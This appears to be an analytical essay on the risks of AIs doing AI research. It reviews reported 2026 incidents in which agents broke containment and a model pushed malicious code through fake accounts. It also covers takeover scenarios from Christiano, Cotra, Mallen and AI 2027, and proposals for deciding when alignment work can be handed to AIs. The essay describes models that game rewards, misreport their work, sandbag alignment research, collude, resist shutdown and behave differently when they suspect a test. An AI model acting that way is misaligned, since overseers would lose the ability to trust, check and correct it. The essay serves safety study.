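OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August, it announced that it had slowed its work, partly by pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the slowdown: the attack, and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting that framework, most of which dated from 2023.

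Anthropic argued at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. It later weakened that argument by admitting in an assessment that testing before release gave no sign of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's.

OpenAI's containment failed again in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to document a system's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases as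 rigorous for AI.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's new arrangements. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires reviews before staff can use a research model and again before its release. Its strongest models also continually test the containment. OpenAI therefore needs those models to report the gaps they find, but none of the agents METR studied reported such gaps in July.

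## How AIs that seek good scores could gain control through AI development

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how a test would score them, and nothing published so far suggests that they were seeking power. Several researchers have argued that AIs seeking good scores could still lead to humans losing control of AI. Some made this argument several years before any model was capable of such an attack.

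Humans could lose control to AIs in two ways. In a direct takeover, AIs deliberately seize control by force or deception. An indirect takeover happens through the AI work that people use to build and judge later AIs, and it doesn't require hostile AIs. Careless work by one model could also let through a successor that takes control on purpose.

### Christiano's stories of failing measurements

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, described a gradual failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI makes it much easier to reach any goal that people can measure quickly, because a system can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever works. For example, a system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for a candidate, but not how to help him decide whether he should.

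For a while, people notice when a measure fails and improve it. As the world gets more complicated, they need AIs to notice and fix these failures too, and those AIs also aim at something measurable. Christiano thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, since they really would be getting richer for a time.

This could happen without any AI wanting power, but Christiano also described a danger in which some AIs do. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, and these would score well because that helps them gain it. They would behave well until society could no longer recover from a widespread failure of its automated systems. He didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Both stories take place in the wider economy, but he expected the same problems to arise inside an AI laboratory if progress was fast enough.

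Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how monitoring of AIs could gradually get worse. In the story, AIs run factories, investments and defence in ways that people can judge only by the results. The early failures are crude. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report income that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can make the messages from it look normal.

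People respond by penalising fraud that comes to light later, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors. This works, because the AIs learn to avoid anything that will eventually look bad. But AIs gradually take over building the cameras and running the audits, and these AIs have learned to make sure that nobody ever reports a problem. People also train AIs to look for hidden dangers, but these AIs can always find something frightening to report, and eventually nobody can tell the real warnings from the false ones. Finally, the AIs seize the sensors and data centres, replace the data with images of good news, and stop anyone who tries to intervene.

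Only that last step requires AIs that plan to deceive people. Until then, each AI only has to do what its training rewarded. Christiano didn't think the story was the most likely outcome. He had assumed that alignment was harder and society more competent than he expected, putting each at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of what he thought possible. He also left out the alignment research that people would do with AI help in the meantime, which companies are now counting on.

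### Cotra's model that secures its own reward

Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), told a story about one company and one model. The company, Magma, trains a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, with human approval as the main reward. The story then has four steps:

1. Alex becomes good at planning and learns how its own training works. Magma could hardly prevent this, because it wants Alex to do machine-learning research.
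2. Alex learns that honesty sometimes costs it reward, because the people grading it make mistakes. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score better by keeping quiet. So Alex learns to do whatever looks best to its graders, which she calls "playing the training game".
3. Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on research. They change the world so quickly that people can no longer judge individual decisions, and reward the copies according to crude signs such as rising profits.
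4. Eventually the copies are capable enough to seize the computers that record their rewards. This would earn them more than continuing to please people, so they do it.

In the final step, Alex keeps doing what it learned to do, which is to get as much reward as possible, but now people can't stop it. Cotra thinks Alex would probably take control even if it had come to want something other than reward, since most aims are easier to pursue without human supervision. That is a much broader claim about how capable AIs would behave, and her story offers little evidence for it.

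Her conclusion depends on three assumptions: that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce them, and that companies take only obvious precautions against a takeover. If all three held, she thought a takeover was more likely than not. She chose the assumptions about racing and precautions to make the danger clear, without claiming that they were true. In the essay's *Appendices*, she wrote that a takeover wasn't inevitable, but that avoiding it would probably require a different training strategy, because testing for bad behaviour and training it away wouldn't be enough.

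Some of the early steps look more plausible now that models reason about how a grader will score them, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The final step is still conjecture, since nothing published shows a model trying to take lasting control of its own rewards.

### Why fitness-seekers are safer than schemers

Alex Mallen builds on both writers in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026). A fitness-seeking AI wants something closely tied to success in training. It might want a high reward on its current task, or want training to reinforce each action it takes, or want the company to keep using it. Mallen thinks much of the danger comes from AIs that are only partly motivated this way and are otherwise helpful.

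He considers fitness-seekers safer than schemers in several ways. Their aims are modest. Giving an AI a high score takes a company almost no resources, so the AI may not need to fight for one. They are also selfish, in that each copy cares about its own task. A reward-seeking copy would report another copy's cheating if rewarded for doing so, and it has no reason to sabotage research to help a future AI.

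Misbehaviour is also easier to see in AIs that seek good scores than in schemers, which can behave well for years while they wait for an opportunity. An AI that cares only about its current task has to cheat during that task if it cheats at all, and it may not mind if someone finds out a month later.

An AI that wants the company to keep using it is less reassuring. It has a reason to hide its own faults and those of other copies, because the company might withdraw or retrain the whole model if it discovered them. Mallen considers this the kind of fitness-seeker closest to a schemer.

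It is risky to rely on AIs being selfish, since some of OpenAI's agents sacrificed their own runs to help the group in the July incident. OpenAI had trained most of them to cooperate, so other models might not do the same, but companies will probably want automated researchers to cooperate too.

### Four routes to disaster

Mallen describes four ways fitness-seekers could still cause humans to lose control. He believes they account for most of the risk from misaligned AIs that aren't schemers, though he calls the analysis speculative.

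**Work that only looks sound.** He calls this "Potemkin work", after the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A fitness-seeker tries to do well only where somebody might check, so a company can end up with false confidence in its safety plans even if no AI intends any harm. This is the only route that closely resembles something people already see, the apparent-success-seeking that Greenblatt described.

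An AI could also do poor work because it lacks the skill or hardly tries. A fitness-seeker, by contrast, tries to guess how people will check its work, which may make it easier to correct. If it trusts its developers, they might improve its work just by describing a better standard that they will use to grade it. They would have to be honest, because an AI that learned they had lied about grading would stop believing them.

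An AI's motives could change after it is deployed, and the new motives could spread to other copies. A company might test a model, find only modest aims, and put many copies to work. One copy could then acquire an ambitious, long-term aim, either by chance or because someone gave it a very ambitious task. Or it might hide a mistake, then hide the cover-up, and so have more and more to lose if people find out. A reward-seeker might also realise that nobody is scoring it any more. It isn't clear what it would then want, and the AI might not know either.

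A copy of an AI that acquired a long-term aim could pass it to other copies through shared notes, memory or code. It would benefit from recruiting them, whereas a copy that only wants a good score today has no reason to spread that aim. An ambitious aim could therefore prevail even if it was very rare at first. If each copy had a one in ten million chance per day of acquiring one, and a company ran 300,000 copies, the chance that at least one would do so within 30 days is about 59%. Testing a few thousand conversations before release would almost certainly miss such a rare event.

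Mallen's real example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a period often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X as the idea spread. OpenAI's agents also spread plans and methods through their message board in July. Neither case shows a long-term aim spreading, so this step remains conjecture. Mallen still considers the spread of such aims the most plausible way for a model used inside a company to directly cause a catastrophe at present, though he doesn't think any such way is likely. He recommends that companies restrict AIs' use of communication channels that people can't read, and keep auditing models after deploying them.

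**Manipulation by others.** If a company can satisfy an AI with few resources, so can someone else. A hacker, or an AI with larger ambitions, could promise high rewards to fitness-seeking copies in return for help taking control. The promise would be believable if the takeover looked likely to succeed, because the winner could then keep it using almost none of its resources. The copies could help without wanting power themselves. Mallen also thinks an AI might try to please whoever it expects to be in power later, even if they have never contacted it. He calls this plausible but quite uncertain, and there is no evidence of it yet.

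A sufficiently capable fitness-seeker might take control to guarantee the outcome it seeks. Cotra's story ends this way. Such a takeover requires intent and far more capability than bad research does. Mallen thinks a smaller violation could lead up to it. An AI might run unmonitored copies of itself, perhaps just to explore the company's systems. Those copies could think for a long time, and they would know that people might discover them. This would give them a reason to prevent people from finding out or being able to respond.

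### How AIs could pass on their faults

AIs that do AI research are unusually able to influence later AIs, because they help build the next model and judge whether it is safe. At each stage, an AI could pass on a fault, whether through carelessness or on purpose.

| Work the AI does | What a careless AI might do | What an AI seeking control might do |
|---|---|---|
| Write training tasks and graders | Leave loopholes that reward cheating | Reward the successor for loyalty to itself |
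| Prepare training data | Include reports that overstate their results | Plant examples that teach a hidden aim |
| Build safety tests | Leave out long or difficult cases | Leave out tests that the successor would fail |
| Maintain monitoring | Break a monitor and not mention it | Switch a monitor off for certain activities |
| Write the safety report | Omit awkward results | Hide evidence that the successor is dangerous |

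These faults could get worse with each model. Suppose an AI writes a grader that accepts research reports with missing experiments. Its successor trains with that grader and learns to skip experiments more often. The successor then writes the graders for the next model, and may be even less likely to check for missing experiments. Each model would be worse at safety research than its developers believe, even though nobody chose this outcome.

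There is much more evidence of carelessness than of deliberate interference. Anthropic has found loopholes that reward cheating in its own training tasks, and models have omitted awkward results from their reports. As for deliberate interference, a model in one of Anthropic's experiments sabotaged a tool for detecting cheating. No published work shows an AI giving its own aims to a successor outside an experiment.

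Greenblatt and Mallen expect companies to start training models on the real work the models do internally, since this is an obvious way to fix careless work. In their essay for Redwood Research, they warn that this training could also teach AIs to care about results over much longer periods, such as whether anyone ever notices a hack. The AIs might also maintain the code that trains them, and so have a chance to tamper with it. Mallen adds that if each copy's reward depended on how well the whole project went, the copies would no longer be selfish, because they would all want the same thing.

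Such training could also make AIs safer in one respect, because their motives can drift less if every action has to score well. Whether the training is dangerous may depend on how long the tasks are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that the main question is whether training tasks last long enough to reward an AI for gathering resources and power.

### Agent-3 and Agent-4 in *AI 2027*

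In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues described month by month how one model's faults could lead to a takeover by its successors. They warned that much of the scenario was guesswork.

A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds a model called Agent-3 in March 2027. The company then follows the plan that Leike helped to set out: align the model with existing methods, check that this has worked, and use the model to align the next one. Agent-3 is honest where OpenBrain could check its honesty during training, and elsewhere it does what looks good to OpenBrain, though it isn't plotting against anyone. It sometimes uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. As training continues, researchers catch it lying less often, but they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. People need several days to check one day of its work.

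OpenBrain goes ahead, and by September it has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. The copies of Agent-3 more or less try to align Agent-4, but they fail for the same reasons human researchers failed with Agent-3. They can't reliably tell success from failure, and the people in charge won't give up enough performance for safety. Agent-3 also runs the safety tests, without thinking hard about whether the tests give people an accurate picture. The tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. Up to this point, Agent-3's carelessness is enough to explain what goes wrong.

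Agent-4 has its own aims, which are to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It doesn't need to escape or attack anyone, because OpenBrain will let it design its successor, Agent-5. It does most of its work as instructed, but deliberately does badly on the small part of alignment research that might expose it or solve the alignment problem. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

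OpenBrain finds some evidence of this. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using its intelligence to do them badly. Tools that examine Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception, but these tools also give false alarms. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor two months behind.

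In the first of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 slightly, and the warning signs disappear because Agent-4 has become more careful. OpenBrain then builds Agent-5. The older monitors can't keep up with Agent-5, Agent-4 is colluding with it, and Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring system. Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence, and the committee keeps giving it more authority. The indirect takeover has become a direct one, although Agent-5 still hasn't openly attacked anyone.

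In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The AI Futures Project has since had doubts about how easy this would be. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explores a version in which Agent-4 resists, which the project considers plausible.

The scenario's description of Agent-3 is close to what researchers now report about real models. The change from Agent-3 to Agent-4 is much more speculative. It assumes that more training turns a liking for success into long-term aims that all the copies share, and that the model reasons in a form people can't read. *AI 2027* notes that misalignment would be much easier to notice, and the story more optimistic, if AIs still did most of their reasoning in English.

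### How correction can hide misbehaviour

When OpenBrain retrained Agent-4, the warning signs disappeared but the problem remained. The same could happen with less capable AIs. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described increasingly serious ways for an AI to corrupt a measurement. It might flatter the person grading it, interfere with a test, falsify a log, or break into a server so that nobody could find out what had happened.

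If people later discover the deception and give it a low reward, deceiving them was a mistake even for an AI that cares only about reward. The AI could learn never to deceive people, or to deceive them only when they won't find out. Either lesson avoids the penalty, and Christiano said it was unclear which one training would teach. Cotra expects that penalising a failed attempt to seize control would probably make Alex more patient.

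Companies also choose which models to keep. Suppose a company's methods could produce 100 models, of which 60 cheat openly, 30 are honest, and 10 cheat only when nobody will notice. The company's inspection rejects 95% of the open cheats and 20% of the hidden ones, leaving three open cheats, eight hidden cheats and all 30 honest models. This raises the share of honest models from 30% to 73%, but most of the remaining cheats are now hidden.

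Now suppose the training tasks reward cheating so strongly that nine in ten of the honest models score too poorly to keep. Three open cheats, three honest models and eight hidden cheats remain, so a model that passes both stages is more likely than not to be a hidden cheat. The inspection works as well as before, but the faulty rewards have removed most of the honest models it was supposed to let through. A stricter inspection would help only if it could catch the hidden cheats, so the company would do better to fix the rewards.

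Mallen warns that each round of correction could leave a form of misbehaviour that is harder to find than the last. Some of the remedies might also contribute. For example, developers use inoculation prompting to protect a model's values from the effects of training. A capable model would understand this and might start thinking about how to protect its own aims. Nobody has shown that this happens.

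### Would an AI with modest aims want control?

Mallen argues that a capable AI that wants a high score might see taking control as a more reliable way to get it, because people are unpredictable. He has some doubts about this, since such an AI doesn't obviously need to control the world.

An AI that cares only about its score has more reason to attempt a takeover if it doubts that people will keep rewarding cooperation. Suppose a successful takeover would give it a score of 1, a failed attempt 0, and cooperation 0.99. Attempting a takeover is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99%. But if the AI thinks there is only an 80% chance that people will keep giving it 0.99, and that it will otherwise get 0, cooperation is worth about 0.79. An 80% chance of success is then enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

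This is why Mallen wants companies to explore deals with AIs. If a company could credibly promise a fitness-seeker most of what it wanted as long as it appeared to cooperate, the AI would have less reason to take risks and would be harder for others to bribe. An AI that otherwise wanted to help might also do better work, because it would no longer need to chase a high score. Mallen thinks such deals might make AIs safer for a time, but doesn't expect them to work at every level of capability. Companies could also give each AI a smaller task, which would leave it fewer chances to gain control before the task ended, though the AIs would work together less well.

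Another reason he doubts the fourth route is that, by the time AIs can take over, developers may be shaping the thinking of new models directly instead of rewarding their behaviour. Those models may not be fitness-seekers, and they could be either safer or more dangerous.

An AI with modest aims can still produce work that only looks sound. Agent-3 was not seeking control, but OpenBrain lost control partly because of what Agent-3 did.

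### Would people see the danger coming?

The visibility of fitness-seeking is an advantage. Christiano said that if these problems were real, researchers would probably get clear experimental evidence in advance. Mallen hopes such evidence could justify a pause, or more expensive safety methods that companies would otherwise reject. OpenAI slowed down and strengthened its containment after the July incident, which shows that an incident can change what a company does.

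But the evidence could remain ambiguous. Developers might find bad behaviour in each new model, train it away, and find less of it every year. Cotra points out that they would see this pattern whether alignment was working or models were learning to anticipate the tests. Optimists and pessimists could cite the same results for years. There may also be strong commercial and military reasons to prefer the optimistic reading.

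Fixing small problems quickly could leave people with less warning of larger ones. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano suggested that a society good at fixing small problems might never see a medium-sized failure, the kind most likely to persuade people to take expensive precautions. Mallen fears that people will get used to behaviour that worsens gradually. Greenblatt adds that AIs could constantly report problems without making anyone safer if people didn't know how to fix them.

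### Could careless AIs buy time?

Careless AIs are also less useful for capabilities research, so they might delay the arrival of dangerous models. Mallen accepts that this delay could help if safety depends mainly on people doing the research themselves while AI development slows. The extra time would have to outweigh the harm careless AIs do to society's understanding of what is happening. He also suspects that an AI able to do good work on vague, hard-to-check problems would have the skills to set off very rapid AI progress, so making AIs less careless could make the danger arrive sooner.

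However, careless help hinders capabilities research less than safety research, because capabilities work is easier to check. Mallen thinks a company might fully automate capabilities research, and speed it up much further, while its AIs were still too careless to help much with safety. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up suggests that today's carelessness isn't holding capabilities back much. Any delay would also be most useful if people spent it doing safety research themselves, but the companies plan to give much of that research to the AIs.

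## Proposals for deciding when alignment research can be handed to AIs

A company that plans to hand alignment research to AIs needs a way to tell when the AIs are ready. Joe Carlsmith, Josh Clymer and Ryan Greenblatt have each proposed one. All three think a handover could go well, but they disagree about how well the AIs must behave first and how much a company can learn by testing them.

*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. A company could rely on AI research that nobody can check and still have people decide whether to release the next model. But if those people know only what the AIs tell them, their control over the decision provides less protection than it seems to. Clymer imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. One person would need about 20 years to do that much work, so human approval would be a formality,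 whatever the company's rules require.

### Carlsmith: start with work that people can check

People can judge a piece of work by examining the output or by examining the process that produced it. To find out whether a physics textbook is accurate, someone can check its claims or ask who wrote and reviewed it. Carlsmith points out that most judgements mix the two. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi, but only because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. If the suspect were far cleverer, the same alibi would be weaker evidence.

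A company can judge the output of an AI's alignment research by repeating the experiment, checking the proof or thinking through the argument, perhaps with help from other AIs. It can also judge the process that produced the research by studying the AI, including how it behaves on many other tasks and whether its internal activity shows signs of deception. The company has to rely more on what it knows about the AI when the output is harder to check.

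This is why Carlsmith would automate experimental research first and use it to study how far AIs can be trusted with conceptual work. Suppose researchers can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some evidence about how it would do on level 3. They could also withhold recent string theory results from an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce those results. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them.

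At the start, the plan requires little of the AIs, because an AI that cuts corners can still do useful experiments if the checks catch the shortcuts. For conceptual work, researchers also need evidence that the AI's good behaviour carries over to questions they can't judge. Carlsmith's milestone is an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People could still supervise it, stepping in only when they saw a problem.

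Anthropic's August experiment supports the early part of this plan, because its agents found useful training methods even though a few tried to cheat. The later part has less support. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents failed at research that had no score to improve, and one of the two methods that Wen and colleagues moved from chat to other tasks made a model worse at programming. The proposed experiments are also hardest to run where they matter most. Researchers can't easily measure whether AI help leads people to the right answer in philosophy or alignment strategy, because they don't agree on the right answers. Carlsmith suggests using narrower questions on which philosophers do agree, such as whether an objection is strong.

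He is cautiously optimistic that reaching the milestone won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. But he accepts that deciding whether the AI is safe enough is partly a conceptual problem, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement. Bowkis and colleagues expect serious errors in this task, for reasons that apply even to AIs that aren't scheming.

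### Clymer: as safe as the people they replace

In 2025, Clymer proposed that a company should hand a job to AIs when that would be safer than keeping people in charge of it. Human supervisors also make mistakes, leak secrets and ignore alarms that go off too often, so removing them could sometimes improve safety.

To take over alignment research, AIs would have to be at least as capable as the people they replace in every way that matters for the job, including anticipating dangers and considering where they might be wrong. They would also have to be about as safe as they appear, and stay at least as safe as those people until the job is done.

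Clymer would test capability much as an employer assesses job applicants. Experts would talk to the AIs at length, and staff would work with them for months. In place of a track record on long projects, the company could remove all AI safety research from a certain year from the training data and see whether the AIs rediscovered it. He expects trust to be harder to establish. He argues that good behaviour normally carries over from one task to a similar one, so an AI that behaves well in realistic tests will probably behave well in the job. The main exceptions are interference by an outsider and an AI that deliberately behaves better during tests. He therefore thinks human researchers should concentrate on ruling out that kind of deception and leave most later problems to the AIs.

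The job may take the equivalent of many years, though, and no company can run a test that long each time it changes a model. Clymer proposes going in small steps. To illustrate, he described an AI that faithfully imitates a top researcher working for three months. Its copies build and check an AI that imitates six months of work, which then helps build one that imitates a year. After seven doublings, the AI imitates 32 years of work. Each AI only has to judge a successor somewhat more capable than itself. Clymer chose this method because it is easy to discuss, and he didn't expect developers to use it exactly.

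If each step had a 95% chance of preserving good behaviour, independently of the others, all seven would succeed only about 70% of the time. Clymer thinks errors need not add up like this, because AIs that behave well would look for faults and correct them. He compares good behaviour to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push. He doesn't know whether real AIs would behave this way. He also wants the AIs to differ from each other, so that they can't all be persuaded by the same bad idea.

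Critics pressed Clymer on the first step. One asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to do better. If an organisation were wrong about when powerful AI will arrive, and its judges always gave the prize to essays that agreed with it, an AI trained on their judgements would learn to agree too. Clymer replied that he would train AIs on how the best researchers change their minds rather than on what they currently believe. That should help, but the judges still have to recognise good reasons to change one's mind.

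Another critic gave the example of a kind, well-behaved musician who takes charge of a country's economy and ruins it. The musician's kindness was real, but the new job needed skills that kindness doesn't provide. Clymer would test those skills separately. But the most important skill here is judging whether a more capable AI is safe, and a company can't test that skill on a dangerous AI.

The comparison with people also has a weakness, which is that it doesn't assess the absolute level of risk, as Clymer acknowledges. If keeping people in charge carried a 40% risk of catastrophe and handing over carried 35%, the AIs would be ready by his standard. His test can therefore help a company choose between two ways of going ahead, but not decide whether to go ahead at all.

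### Greenblatt: good enough to improve their successors

Greenblatt asks for more than this, partly because he has a bigger job in mind. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), he considers AIs that would do virtually all the work of building their successors, deal with outside dangers such as reckless rival projects, and make strategic decisions.

Greenblatt says AIs that take over alignment research need *broad alignment*. They must faithfully pursue people's interests in huge, open-ended tasks that nobody can check and that are unlike anything in their training. They must accept correction and shutdown through official channels, and they mustn't seek power for themselves. They must also keep behaving this way over time. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies running for months at perhaps 50 times human speed, long enough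 for the group to adopt strange beliefs or for its aims to drift.

Greenblatt's target is the level of top human experts in safety research. The AIs should have comparable judgement and use it, so that the result is about as good as if a varied group of fairly virtuous safety researchers had done the work. He thinks the judgement of any of several well-known researchers would do, and he names four who disagree a great deal, including Kokotajlo. One could object that top researchers disagree about almost everything important, but experiments would settle some disputes, and the AIs would have enough time to pursue several approaches at once. Greenblatt admits that nobody really knows what level is sufficient.

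He would not wait for AIs much more capable than these. Greater capability makes scheming more likely and the work harder to oversee, and AIs at the level of top experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people. Those AIs could then decide whether to trust something more capable.

The AIs don't have to be perfect at the start, because part of their job is to make their successors better aligned and wiser. Greenblatt says AIs that are good enough to do that, and to avoid a catastrophe along the way, are in a "Basin of Good Deference". This is similar to Clymer's bowl, but it requires good judgement as well as good intentions. An AI with excellent intentions could still leave the basin by building more capable systems faster than it learned to make them safe.

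A simple example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose an AI misreports some share of its research, and training each new model adds 2 percentage points of misreporting. Suppose also that AIs that misreport less than 20% of their work are careful enough to halve the share their successors inherit, while AIs that misreport 20% or more miss so much that the inherited share grows by a fifth.

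| Generation | Starts at 15% | Starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 25% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 32% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 40.4% |
| 4 | 5.4% | 50.5% |

The share in the middle column settles at 4%, while the share in the other column keeps getting worse. The two companies could be using the same methods, and each would find it hard to tell which column it was in, because the misreporting that matters is on work that nobody can check. These numbers are invented, and no experiment has yet shown where the edge of a real basin lies. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but less sure how hard it is to reach.

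Staying in it also takes effort that could have gone into capabilities, which Greenblatt calls a tax. The tax could be close to zero if researchers find methods that work at every level, or it could exceed 100%, meaning that more effort goes into keeping the AIs trustworthy than into making them more capable. If rivals are close behind, a company may not be able to spare that effort. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that AIs with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as a month. This estimate assumes that the company has already given them the good start.

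### Testing behaviour on work that nobody can check

Greenblatt would start by ruling out anything that could make tests badly misleading, above all scheming. He would then build tests of how the AIs behave, and after that improve the AIs against those tests without overfitting (making them good at the tests and little else). In practice, a company would begin building tests before ruling out scheming, so some of what it learned might later turn out not to apply.

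For the tests themselves, he suggests several sources:

- Research in another field where experts can judge the result, with the known answers removed from the AI's training data.
- Trial periods on real safety work, starting with projects where mistakes would do little harm.
- Short exams on conceptual problems, or on how the AI applies its rules in unfamiliar situations.
- Traps in which the AI could easily get a high score by cheating.

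Some organisations also have unpublished conceptual research. Greenblatt mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory behind AI risk. An AI can't have read this work, so researchers could test whether it reaches the same findings or improves on them.

If AIs will have five months after a handover and work 50 times as fast as people, a one-month trial covers about four years of human work. The bigger obstacle is that people may need many months, or even years, to judge what the AIs produced. They could also judge it wrongly, and if a company kept adjusting its AIs to please them, it could end up with AIs that share their mistakes.

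Greenblatt would deliberately make training worse and measure how the AI's behaviour changes. Suppose a company trains four versions of a model with graders that catch 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of omissions, all on tasks that experts can later check thoroughly. If the versions leave out 2%, 6%, 12% and 20% of their failed experiments, good behaviour depends heavily on good grading, and the AI will probably do badly on tasks nobody can grade. If all four leave out about 2%, there is some reason to hope that the AI will stay honest in work that nobody can check. Greenblatt would also vary the length and difficulty of the tasks, and he doesn't expect the results to form a neat curve.

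The same approach can reveal overfitting. Researchers would choose between training methods using quick tests, then measure the winner with slower and better ones. A large drop in performance would mean that they had partly been selecting for passing the quick tests. Greenblatt also prefers methods that researchers have some reason to expect to work over those that merely score best. The methods at the top of the leaderboard for Anthropic's agents were barely safer in an outside audit than those in the middle.

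This approach deals directly with careless research, which Clymer's argument leaves largely to ordinary testing. A commenter told Clymer that ruling out deception isn't enough, because an AI must also try hard on long, confusing tasks, and that this effort could be difficult to test. Clymer replied that he didn't expect such testing to be hard in principle, though it could be expensive. The evidence since then favours the commenter, as Anthropic's tests of diligence are still short and simple, and Lindsey's team finds that alignment training often carries over poorly.

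The three proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Behaviour it requires | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Little for work people can check; good faith for the rest | Check the output where possible, and study how behaviour carries over from easier work to harder |
| Clymer | At least as safe and capable as the people replaced | Realistic trials on shorter work, then a series of small steps to longer work |
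| Greenblatt | Faithful effort on tasks nobody can check, at the level of top experts | Varied trials, with training made deliberately worse to see what good behaviour depends on |

### Models that know they are being tested

Every entry in the last column assumes that an AI behaves in tests much as it does elsewhere. Justifying that assumption is the first step in Greenblatt's plan, although his essay mostly assumes this step succeeds and discusses the later ones. Clymer treats the assumption as the main thing to establish, and Carlsmith accepts that studying behaviour doesn't work on an AI that is deliberately misleading the people studying it.

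The latest models make this assumption harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may not be sure of it, and may not behave differently because of it. But if it did behave differently, few tests would be left to reveal the fault. Suppose a model hides a failed experiment in 5% of tasks, but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects 480 out of 500 tests. Only the remaining 20 could reveal the habit, and there is a 36% chance that all 20 would look clean. If the model never suspected a test, the 500 tests would almost certainly expose the habit.

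Anthropic's own measure is narrower, because it counts only audits in which awareness of being tested influenced the model's choices. As cheema notes, the 43% for Mythos 5.2 was up from 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

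A model's awareness that it is being tested would do no harm if the model behaved the same without it. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it is being tested, and developers could check for this by running the same task with more or fewer signs of a test. Fable 5.2 failed a small check of this kind when peralice told it that a task came from a benchmark.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also use that as an excuse to behave badly. In July 2026 the Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)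 reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

The Institute's researchers then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in many situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that nothing is real. That seems right, since a model that talks itself into believing its victims are simulated could do the same outside a test.

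Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they are better at recognising tests. A company deciding whether to hand alignment research to AIs would face the same question about its own good results, and much more would depend on the answer.

Reading the model's reasoning could help, but that is becoming less reliable too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving agent and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. Trial periods on real work are harder for a model to recognise as tests, because to some extent they aren't tests. But they can't include the situations that matter most, such as a real chance to take control. Greenblatt suggests deceiving the AI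 about how it is being tested, if necessary by building an entire fake world, and watching whether its behaviour changes. This may be hard to do with models that already suspect a test in almost every case.

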